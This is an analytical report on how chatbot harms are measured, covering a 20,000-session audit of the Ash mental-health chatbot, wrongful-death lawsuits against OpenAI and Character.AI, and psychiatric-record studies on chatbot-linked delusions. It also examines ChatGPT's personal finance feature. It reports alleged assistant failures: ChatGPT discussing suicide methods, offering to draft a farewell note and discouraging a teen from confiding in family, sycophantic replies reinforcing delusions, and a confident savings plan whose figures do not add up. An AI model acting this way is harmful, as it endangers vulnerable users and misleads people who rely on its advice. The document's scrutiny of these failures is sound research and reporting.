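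Claude also did the labelling in that study. Anthropic refined its instructions until Claude's labels agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time. That level of agreement may be high enough to separate coaching from small talk, but it would be far too low to count something that occurs in one or two conversations in a thousand.

Anthropic also uses real conversations in the test where a model takes over a troubled exchange halfway through. It reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the conversation badly, so Anthropic says the test measures whether a newer model can recover from such a start, not how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning.

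Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any figures of this kind.

### 20,000 sessions with Ash

Stamatis and colleagues did a much fuller audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They randomly sampled 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

Ash has two ways of responding to risk. The conversational model can give a helpline number in its reply. Separately, a classifier screens only the user's messages, not the model's replies. Its first stage flags messages broadly, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If this second stage confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

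The researchers wanted to find sessions in which the classifier had missed a real risk and Ash had not given crisis resources. An LLM judge read each session four times, looking for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. If the judge flagged a session that the classifier had missed, two psychologists checked whether the risk was real and whether Ash had given crisis resources anyway. A third psychologist decided when they disagreed.

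| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge flagged the session | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had already caught it | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed it | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed the risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash had given crisis resources in its reply | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians found no case in which someone expressed suicidal thoughts and received no crisis resources. The three failures all involved self-injury. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to it at the very end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without naming any service, although it had named one a week earlier and did so again three days later.

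#### The denominator

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged sessions. But clinicians reviewed 264 of the 800 and found them harmless, and a chatbot can't fail to help someone who wasn't at risk. Among the 80 confirmed sessions, the rate is 3.75%. That overstates the problem, because these were the sessions the classifier had missed, and they were probably harder than average.

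No clinician checked the 456 sessions that the classifier caught. If the risk was real in all of them, Ash failed in 3 of 536 risky sessions, or 0.56%. The true rate among the risky sessions that the judge flagged is therefore between 0.56% and 3.75%.

One safeguard isn't enough. Even if all 456 catches were correct, the classifier missed 80 of 536 risky sessions, or 15%. The conversational model still gave the helpline in 77 of those 80. It can use context that a classifier may not connect. One user, for example, had explained a private code for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later used only the code, the classifier did not respond, but the model understood and gave crisis resources.

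### The random sample and the rule of three

The judge could also have missed risky sessions, and the psychologists would never have seen them. To check for this, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 sessions, chosen at random, without telling them what the judge or the classifier had found. The clinicians identified six sessions with suicidal ideation or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

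The researchers found no failures in 600 sessions and used the rule of three to work out how high the failure rate could still be. If a share *p* of all sessions fail, the chance of seeing no failures in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 600 sessions, the upper bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. If the true rate were higher, a random sample of this size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

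The 0.5% refers to all sessions, but only about 1% of the sampled sessions involved any risk. If Ash failed in 0.5% of all sessions, it would be failing in about half of those that involved risk. The sample contains only six such sessions, too few to rule out a failure rate much below half.

The estimate of the judge's recall has the same weakness. The judge flagged all six risky sessions, a recall of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The lower limit is 54% because a judge with that recall would still flag all six sessions about 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025).

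Stamatis and colleagues use this interval to adjust their count of failures. If the judge caught everything, there were three failures in the 20,000 sessions, and if it caught only 54% of them, about five and a half. But this adjustment assumes that Ash did as well in the sessions the judge missed as in those it flagged. Both are language models, so Ash may well have missed the same obscure hints that the judge did.

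The random sample also helps narrow the estimate of the failure rate. If 1% of sessions were risky, about 200 of the 20,000 were. The classifier's 456 catches and the clinicians' 80 confirmations total far more than that, so many of the 456 were probably false alarms. With 200 risky sessions, three failures would be a rate of 1.5%. This figure is rough because one or two more cases among the 600 would change it noticeably.

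### Base rates and the work of reviewers

The judge flagged 11 of the 600 randomly sampled sessions, and 6 of those were risky, so its precision was about 55%. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 harmless sessions, a specificity of 99.16%.

Risky conversations are far rarer with a general-purpose assistant. The table shows the expected results of running a detector with full recall and the same specificity on 100,000 cases, first at the 1% base rate in the Ash sample and then at OpenAI's 0.15%. The last column uses the two ends of the confidence interval for specificity, 98.1% and 99.7%.

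| Base rate | Truly risky | False flags | Precision | Precision across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 830 | 55% | 35% to 77% |
| 0.15% | 150 | about 840 | 15% | 7% to 33% |

The lower row is only an illustration, because the 1% is a share of sessions and the 0.15% is a share of people active in a week, each of whom may have dozens of conversations in that time. OpenAI's figure also covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the clinicians who read the Ash sessions included passing thoughts of suicide and self-injury without any wish to die.

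Still, the example shows how much work reviewers would face. If such a detector screened 900 million people a week, it would flag almost 9 million of them, about 7.5 million wrongly. At five minutes per person, checking them all would take more than 18,000 full-time reviewers. The review team, which Pulitzer Center describes as tiny and unable to keep up, could not do this, so OpenAI must use a more specific detector or send only a small share of the flags to people, as it presumably does before alerting a Trusted Contact.

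Ash's reviewers had the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. In September, the researchers sent a session to clinicians if the judge flagged it in any of its four readings and the classifier had missed it. The clinicians received 276 transcripts and found no risk in 84% of them. They could not sustain this workload, so for December the researchers required flags in at least three of the four readings. Clinicians then had 68 transcripts to read, and about half were truly risky.

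The stricter December rule saved clinicians a great deal of reading and, as far as anyone can tell, missed few failures, although raising a threshold usually means missing more. In September, clinicians had also reviewed the 318 sessions that the judge flagged only once or twice, which the December rule would have ignored. They found no case among them in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. By the rule of three, the failure rate among such sessions is probably below 0.94%.

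Having the judge read the same session several times is an easy way to remove random errors, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time, such as failing to recognise a particular hint.

### Helpline numbers and outcomes

The audit counts a session as a success if the user saw crisis resources from either the classifier or the model. It doesn't grade the rest of the conversation. Ash could refer a user to 988, then agree that their situation was hopeless or help with a farewell note, and the audit would still record a success. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline can be misleading.

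One of the three failures may have helped the user. Ash calmed this person without naming a service, and the user left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had passed after the conversation. A single comment written soon afterwards is weak evidence that Ash helped, but the audit offers even less evidence for the 77 users to whom Ash gave a helpline. Nobody knows how many of them called it, or whether those who did felt better. The researchers acknowledge that they studied safety behaviour, not whether Ash improves people's health.

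The researchers also labelled one session at a time, so a reviewer who saw only the woman's request for help with her letter would probably have found nothing wrong. The sample excluded sessions with fewer than three messages, so someone who wrote once and then closed the app would not be included.

Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors and has funded the research of a fifth, had an interest in a good result. The researchers did describe all three failures, and the clinicians who read the random sample did not know what the software had found. But the transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't check the judgements. Users who agreed to share their conversations may also trust Ash more, or be less distressed, than those who refused.

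Even a flawless audit of Ash would reveal little about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Slingshot AI trained Ash's model on psychotherapy data and designed the product for conversations about feelings. People ask general-purpose assistants for help with things like code, recipes and letters, and may show signs of suicidal intent during any of these conversations. The same paper compares Ash with general-purpose models, but only on scripted prompts and without the safeguards those models have when the public uses them.

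### Outside access to conversations

An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused OpenAI of neglecting "systematic surveillance" for harmful effects and of failing to report them openly. OpenAI had published its estimates from live conversations three weeks earlier, so it was doing some surveillance. The complaint about reporting is stronger, because those estimates didn't include how often ChatGPT replies badly or what happens to users afterwards.

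Independent researchers could fill part of this gap if they had access to the conversations, but they would need a very large sample to get a reliable answer. By the rule of three, clinicians would need to read about 300 risky conversations without finding a failure to conclude that an assistant fails in fewer than 1% of them. If 1% of conversations were risky, as in the Ash sample, they would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find 300 risky ones. If only 0.15% were risky, they would have to read about 200,000.

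Anthropic has begun to give outsiders access on that scale. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic paid for the analysis and checked the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups are free to publish findings that embarrass the company.

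This arrangement protects users' privacy well. The groups received only tallies and short descriptions of similar conversations, not transcripts. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

The same protections would make it hard to audit conversations about suicide. If 0.15% of the 250,000 conversations were risky, there would be about 375 of them, enough to test for a failure rate of 1%. But at that rate only about four would be failures, and Anthropic removes any group of conversations below a minimum size, which it plans to raise substantially. Clinicians also couldn't confirm Claude's judgements by reading the transcripts, the way the psychologists did for Ash.

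Researchers would need to check those judgements. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even when the conversation was fine. Claude's instructions also slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour, so the results can make safety problems seem more common or more serious than they are. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer that there is nothing notable, or using a separate classifier to select conversations first. The classifier would reduce false alarms, but researchers would never see the conversations it missed.

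## Lawsuits, inquests and clinical records

Auditors can read thousands of conversations without learning what happened to the people in them. Lawsuits and medical records start with a person who died or fell ill and work back to what the chatbot wrote. A well-documented case can show how a failure unfolded over months and what the company's software recorded during that time. Cases like this can't show how often such harm occurs, because families don't sue over conversations that went well. A case alone also can't establish that the chatbot caused the harm, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it.

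### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their law firm, Edelson PC, includes claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. These are one side's allegations, and no jury has ruled on them.

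According to the family, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his anxiety by late autumn. By March 2025 he averaged 3.7 hours a day on it. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his relatives see how he felt and offered to draft a farewell note. ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly stored his age.

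The lawyers also blame OpenAI's earlier decisions. They allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm, and that in May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. Some clinicians would defend the new instruction, so the family has a stronger case about what ChatGPT allegedly wrote after staying in the conversation.

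The complaint also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reported that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in tests with single prompts and 73.5% of the time in tests with whole conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before release. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

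### What the moderation software flagged

OpenAI's moderation software estimates the probability that each message or image involves self-harm. The family's lawyers count 377 flagged messages in Adam's conversations, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

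If these figures are right, the main failure came after detection. A single flag may be a false alarm, but twenty a week from one account are much stronger evidence. A novelist might trigger as many flags, but a reviewer could probably tell the difference by reading the 23 highest-scoring messages. OpenAI introduced its alerts to parents only after the family sued.

The software also missed some of the danger. The lawyers say that it scored Adam's last photograph 0% for self-harm, although it had flagged his messages for months. Software that scores each item separately can make this mistake because it ignores context, and it would pass the woman's letter about her dog for the same reason.

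It's unclear when anyone first saw these scores. The lawyers present them as a record that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but don't explain how they obtained them when they give the figures. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so someone could have run the messages through it after Adam's death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it knew.

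### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but saying the full chat history showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. In his last weeks, he had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

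OpenAI also argues that Adam misused the product. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the company's terms of use prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. This defence addresses who is legally responsible, but not whether the replies made his death more likely.

The 100 referrals don't contradict the family's account, since an assistant can direct someone to help and still do harm. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. But safeguards exist largely for people with such a history, so that history doesn't excuse a bad reply.

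The full transcripts could help resolve some of this. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what should become public.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

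In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the chatbot's output was free speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Because the case was at an early stage, the judge decided only that Garcia could try to prove her claims.

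Garcia never had to prove at trial that the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, according to AI Productivity, a technology site. The settlement sets no precedent. It also isn't evidence for her claim, because companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Even a verdict against Character.AI would not have reliably predicted the outcome of a case over ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a tool for any task. Lawyers for the Raines try to narrow the difference between the two products by arguing that GPT-4o's memory, expressions of empathy and constant agreement made it a confidant for the couple's son.

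### The coordinated cases in California

Seven more suits against OpenAI, some over suicide and others over delusions, followed in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', so that one judge would hear them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge is now Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court. Microsoft is also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

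The group grew from 18 cases in June, by the plaintiffs' lawyers' count, to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs are alive and allege that ChatGPT fed their delusions, so the number of cases is not the number of deaths. The cases are also not mainly about children. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion describes five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

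Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. She alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. ChatGPT at first recommended crisis lines but allegedly later echoed Alice's view that they were unhelpful. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Alice used is no longer available, according to the Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Retiring that version protects later users but doesn't settle whether it contributed to Alice's death.

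That answer may be less useful to OpenAI in a newer case. In October 2026, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. Mathias had died the previous April, months after OpenAI updated ChatGPT's handling of suicide. Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into philosophical conversations that romanticised death, and later helped with a practical preparation for it. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems. It filed two other suits at the same time for people who are recovering from psychosis that they allege ChatGPT caused.

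OpenAI's broader defence in the coordinated cases is that ChatGPT is a service and that product liability law therefore doesn't apply. The families answer that OpenAI made deliberate design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, and that these choices are product defects. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still argue negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

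Under either theory, a family must persuade a jury that ChatGPT was more likely than not a substantial factor in one person's death. A jury could decide Adam Raine's case either way without learning whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides overall.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the state cases would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims.

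### Suits by state governments

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. It accused the company of harming children by offering guidance on self-harm, giving information to school shooters and making young users dependent on ChatGPT. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits.

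The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it wasn't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the alleged harms, which include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it, giving dangerous medical advice and giving poor tax advice. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are closer to one investigation than to eight independent ones.

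OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, but conceded that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The article also reports that British Columbia had sued OpenAI in September.

California's attorney general also sued OpenAI on 17 November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

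These suits could succeed without establishing what caused any death. A state that alleges deception has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and internal test results or staff warnings might be enough. The state suits may therefore produce more evidence than the families' suits about how often OpenAI knew its safeguards were failing, but less about how those failures affected people.

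### Coroners and police

An inquest could give a more neutral account than a plaintiff's complaint because a coroner doesn't represent a client. In England and Wales, coroners can examine a person's devices and hear from relatives and doctors, but they are not allowed to decide civil or criminal liability. In 2022, a London coroner concluded that harmful content on social media had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14.

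Comparable findings that name a chatbot as a cause of death are hard to find. Most of the lawsuits concern deaths in the United States, where coroners and medical examiners usually decide only whether a death was a suicide, not what led to it. Families have often had to supply the evidence. According to Wikipedia, a Belgian man died in 2023 after six weeks of conversations with a companion chatbot, and his widow gave the chat logs to the press.

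Tech Justice Law says that the police found no family or emotional cause for Mathias Habib's death. If accurate, this rules out some other explanations, but people often hide suicidal thoughts from their families. Not finding another cause is also much weaker evidence than finding that the chatbot was a cause.

### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Medical records have an advantage over lawsuits because researchers know how many patients they searched. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) examined the records of a psychiatric service that covers about 1.4 million people in central Denmark. Petrova (2026) describes their method in *AI and mental health*.

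The researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes separately and discussed any disagreements.

The researchers judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. Worsening delusions were the most common, in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In some of these, the patient had asked a chatbot about methods, but the notes contained no sign that the reply made things worse. Five patients had used chatbots to count calories in ways that aggravated an eating disorder. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who had used them for practical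 tasks.

The harm rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 38 patients are 0.07% of all patients but 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot. The first figure is probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed patients whose notes named only Claude or Gemini. The second is probably too high for chatbot users in general, because a doctor has more reason to record that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion than that it helped with a routine task. For suicidal thoughts and self-injury, the corresponding figures are 0.01% and 5%.

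Calculating a useful rate would require the number of patients who used chatbots, which nobody recorded. If a fifth of all the patients had used them, the 38 cases would be about 0.35% of users. Even then, the notes wouldn't show that chatbots caused the harm, since these patients were already ill and many might have got worse anyway.

Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes about potential harm became much more common over time. More patients were using chatbots by 2025, and more clinicians had read about the danger, so the increase doesn't show that each conversation became riskier. One of the researchers, Østergaard, had proposed in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, so the team was looking for an effect he expected. But the team also counted constructive uses, and lawsuits don't provide such a count.

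### Psychosis cases at Vanderbilt

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee carried out a larger search, which Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises. They looked only for psychosis, so we can learn little about suicide from the results, but the same kind of search could also work for suicidal patients.

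| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in psychiatric or mental health care | nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Cases counted | Any potentially harmful consequence of chatbot use | Psychosis linked with chatbot use |
| Patients with such a case | 38 | 28 |
| Share of all patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

The two studies agree more closely than the last row suggests. The 11 patients with worsened delusions make up 0.02% of the Danish group, which is close to Vanderbilt's figure. Both counts rely on what clinicians happened to write down.

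The Vanderbilt team also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a generative AI system. These cases show that a delusion can be about AI without a chatbot having produced it. Of the patients whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those with no recorded use. People in a first episode may be more vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them, but they may also be younger and more likely to use one.

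The researchers concluded that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the chatbot-linked cases and was the subject of the delusion in another 21%. That leaves about four patients for whom it might have triggered new symptoms.

Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a model the researchers note was unusually sycophantic. But more than half of the study period fell after that date, so about 16 cases would have appeared then if spread evenly. Chatbot use also grew enormously in those two years. The timing is consistent with sycophancy making psychosis worse, but it would look similar if each user's risk had stayed the same.

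### Reports on single patients

The case report *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, and later for personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic and believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. According to the report, ChatGPT consistently reinforced this belief. He recovered after hospital treatment and was working full time seven months after discharge.

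The account is evidence against the claim that only people with a known illness are at risk, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT started the illness. Bipolar disorder often first appears in early adulthood, and someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk more. Heavy use of ChatGPT could therefore have been an early symptom as well as a contributing cause.

Other reports describe the chatbot as one factor among several. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause but thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

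### How many deaths would occur by coincidence

ChatGPT has so many users that many will die by suicide whatever it does. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, the number of deaths would be

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

or almost 200 a day. This assumes that ChatGPT has no effect at all. With the 900 million users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, the figure would be 81,000. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and country, so the true number could be well above or below this, but it would still be in the tens of thousands.

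Some of these people will have told ChatGPT how they felt. If one in 20 did, 3,600 deaths a year would come after a conversation about suicide, even if ChatGPT's replies never made a difference. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore not evidence that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

These cases aren't evidence that ChatGPT is harmless either. The number of cases could look the same whether ChatGPT increased or reduced suicides among its users by 1%, a change of 720 deaths a year in either direction. If it increased them, few of the families might ever read the chats. The Raines found their son's only by searching his devices. If it reduced them, the people alive because of it would not appear in any lawsuit or coroner's file.

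Coincidence can account for some users dying after they talk to a chatbot, but not for a transcript in which an assistant encourages suicide or helps someone prepare for it. Such a reply is a failure whether or not it changed what the person did, and a developer has reason to fix the problem after a single case.

### Comparisons that could show an effect

To find out whether ChatGPT's replies affect suicide deaths, researchers would need to compare people at similar risk who received different responses. Comparing people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT to people who don't would be misleading, because the first group is already at higher risk and would have more deaths even if every reply helped.

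Psychiatric services could ask every new patient about chatbot use and follow users and non-users for several years. That would provide the denominator missing from the Danish and Vanderbilt studies. Researchers could adjust for diagnosis and earlier suicide attempts, but patients who confide in a chatbot may still be lonelier or more distressed than their records show.

Developers could make a better comparison when they introduce a safeguard. Suppose OpenAI gave a new safeguard to a random half of its 800 million users a year before the other half, and it prevented a tenth of the deaths among people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT. If there were normally 3,600 such deaths a year, or 1,800 in each half, the safeguard would save 180 people in that year.

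That effect would be undetectable among all users, because each half would have about 36,000 deaths and chance alone could easily make the totals differ by 530. Among only those who discuss suicide, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 120, so a drop of 180 would be detectable. Researchers would have to select this group using conversations from before the change, because the safeguard might affect who talks about suicide.

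The company would also have to match accounts to death records in many countries to learn which users had died, and many people who confide in a chatbot would object to that. Withholding a promising safeguard is also hard to justify, although developers often release features in stages for technical reasons and could choose the order at random. A smaller study could ask users for consent and measure suicide attempts or visits to emergency departments, which are much more common than deaths.

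## How developers and regulators handle financial questions

Families have sued developers over suicides, but someone who loses money by following an assistant's advice has few ways to get it back. Developers tell users not to rely on the advice, and financial regulators mostly treat general-purpose assistants as outside their remit.

### What developers say about financial advice

Google's terms for its generative AI services tell users not to rely on them for financial advice and say the output is "not a substitute for advice from a qualified professional". Microsoft's October 2025 terms for its Copilot assistant described it as "for entertainment purposes only". OpenAI's announcement inviting people to connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT and plan big decisions also says that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice".

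OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited customers from providing tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The policies named legal and medical advice as examples, but not financial advice. Anthropic lists investment advice among its high-risk uses, so a business that offers it to consumers through Claude must have a qualified professional review the output. That rule doesn't apply when someone asks Claude directly where to put an inheritance.

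OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells them to give useful information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving regulated advice, to keep disclaimers short and to suggest a professional where appropriate. These instructions are hard to apply to the 58-year-old man with $60,000 to invest. A general explanation of shares and savings accounts is clearly information, but he asked where to put his money, and any direct answer is a recommendation.

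Assistants can also search the web and link to their sources, which helps with facts like this year's tax thresholds. But to judge whether the advice suits the person, the assistant has to ask about debts, job security and when the person will need the money. OpenAI acknowledges that a good answer depends on these details and that it should make clear when more information is needed.

### ChatGPT's personal finance feature

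OpenAI addresses missing details by letting ChatGPT look them up. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature launched on 15 May for American subscribers to Pro, the company's most expensive personal plan. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money.

Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It can't move money or change anything in the accounts. Users can also tell it about things that don't appear on a bank statement, such as a loan from their parents, and it can save these as "financial memories" for later conversations.

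If users disconnect an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already written about their finances stays in the chat history until they delete it. Their ordinary ChatGPT settings determine whether OpenAI can train its models on these conversations.

The feature would solve part of the problem for the man with the inheritance. ChatGPT would have access to his credit card debt and might suggest paying it off first. It would still have no information about his workplace closing next spring or his promise to help his daughter, unless he volunteered it or ChatGPT prompted him for it.

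#### The benchmark

At launch, these conversations used GPT-5.5 Thinking, a reasoning model, by default. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to develop grading criteria and assess ChatGPT's answers on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro, available only on the Pro plan, scored 82.5.

A score of 79 combines the experts' ratings of quality with a measure of accuracy, so it doesn't mean that 21% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI didn't publish the weights. If the two counted equally, a model could score 79 with 98 for quality and 60 for accuracy, or the other way round. The first model would be more dangerous because its errors would be well written. OpenAI also gave no score for human advisers on the same tasks, and didn't say how many answers could have cost someone a lot of money.

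#### A savings plan that doesn't add up

The announcement includes a sample conversation in which a user with linked accounts asks for help saving a little more over the next few months. ChatGPT adds up spending from 1 February to 9 May, sets limits for each category and projects savings of about $705 a month, but the limits would save much less. The table compares the limits with the user's average monthly spending, rounded to the nearest $10.

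| Category | Average spending | Proposed limit | Actual saving | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $500 | $450 | $50 | $200 |
| Shopping | $390 | $300 | $90 | $200 |
| Transport | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $670 | $540 to $650 | $20 to $130 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | none given | $30, if the user cancels some | $30 |
| Total | | | $240 to $350 | $705 |

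The limits would save at most about $490, even if all the spending had fallen in the three full months. Yet ChatGPT advises the user to transfer $500 to savings automatically each month. A user with no other money to spare would run short by at least $150 a month.

This example shows that access to someone's accounts doesn't guarantee a sound plan. ChatGPT also never asks what the savings are for. Its answer is specific and friendly, and few users would divide three months of restaurant bills by 3.2 to check it. OpenAI may have edited the example for the announcement, and one example doesn't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes.

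#### Later rollout and plans

On 25 June, OpenAI extended the feature to the cheaper Plus plan in the United States and to Android phones. The company hopes to offer it to everyone eventually.

OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to help users act on its advice. Through Intuit, an American financial software company, a user could go from a credit card recommendation to an application, or from a question about selling shares to an appointment with a tax expert. Users could then consult a qualified person, but only if they realise they need one. If companies pay for referrals, OpenAI could have a commercial reason for ChatGPT to recommend one card over another. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether Intuit pays for them.

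### No published detector or failure rate

No developer appears to have published a live detector for bad financial advice, a human review process for it, or a failure rate in ordinary use. The table compares what developers have disclosed about suicide and about money.

| | Suicide | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Detector running on live conversations | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | None found |
| Human review of flagged conversations | OpenAI | None found |
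| Estimate of how many people raise the subject | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Change in the rate of bad replies in real use | OpenAI, as a percentage reduction only | None found |
| Absolute rate of bad replies in real use | None found | None found |

The closest figure for financial advice is Anthropic's 9% sycophancy rate for guidance conversations, but it covers all subjects and measures how often Claude was too agreeable, not how often its advice was right. Claude could disagree with a user and still quote the wrong tax rule.

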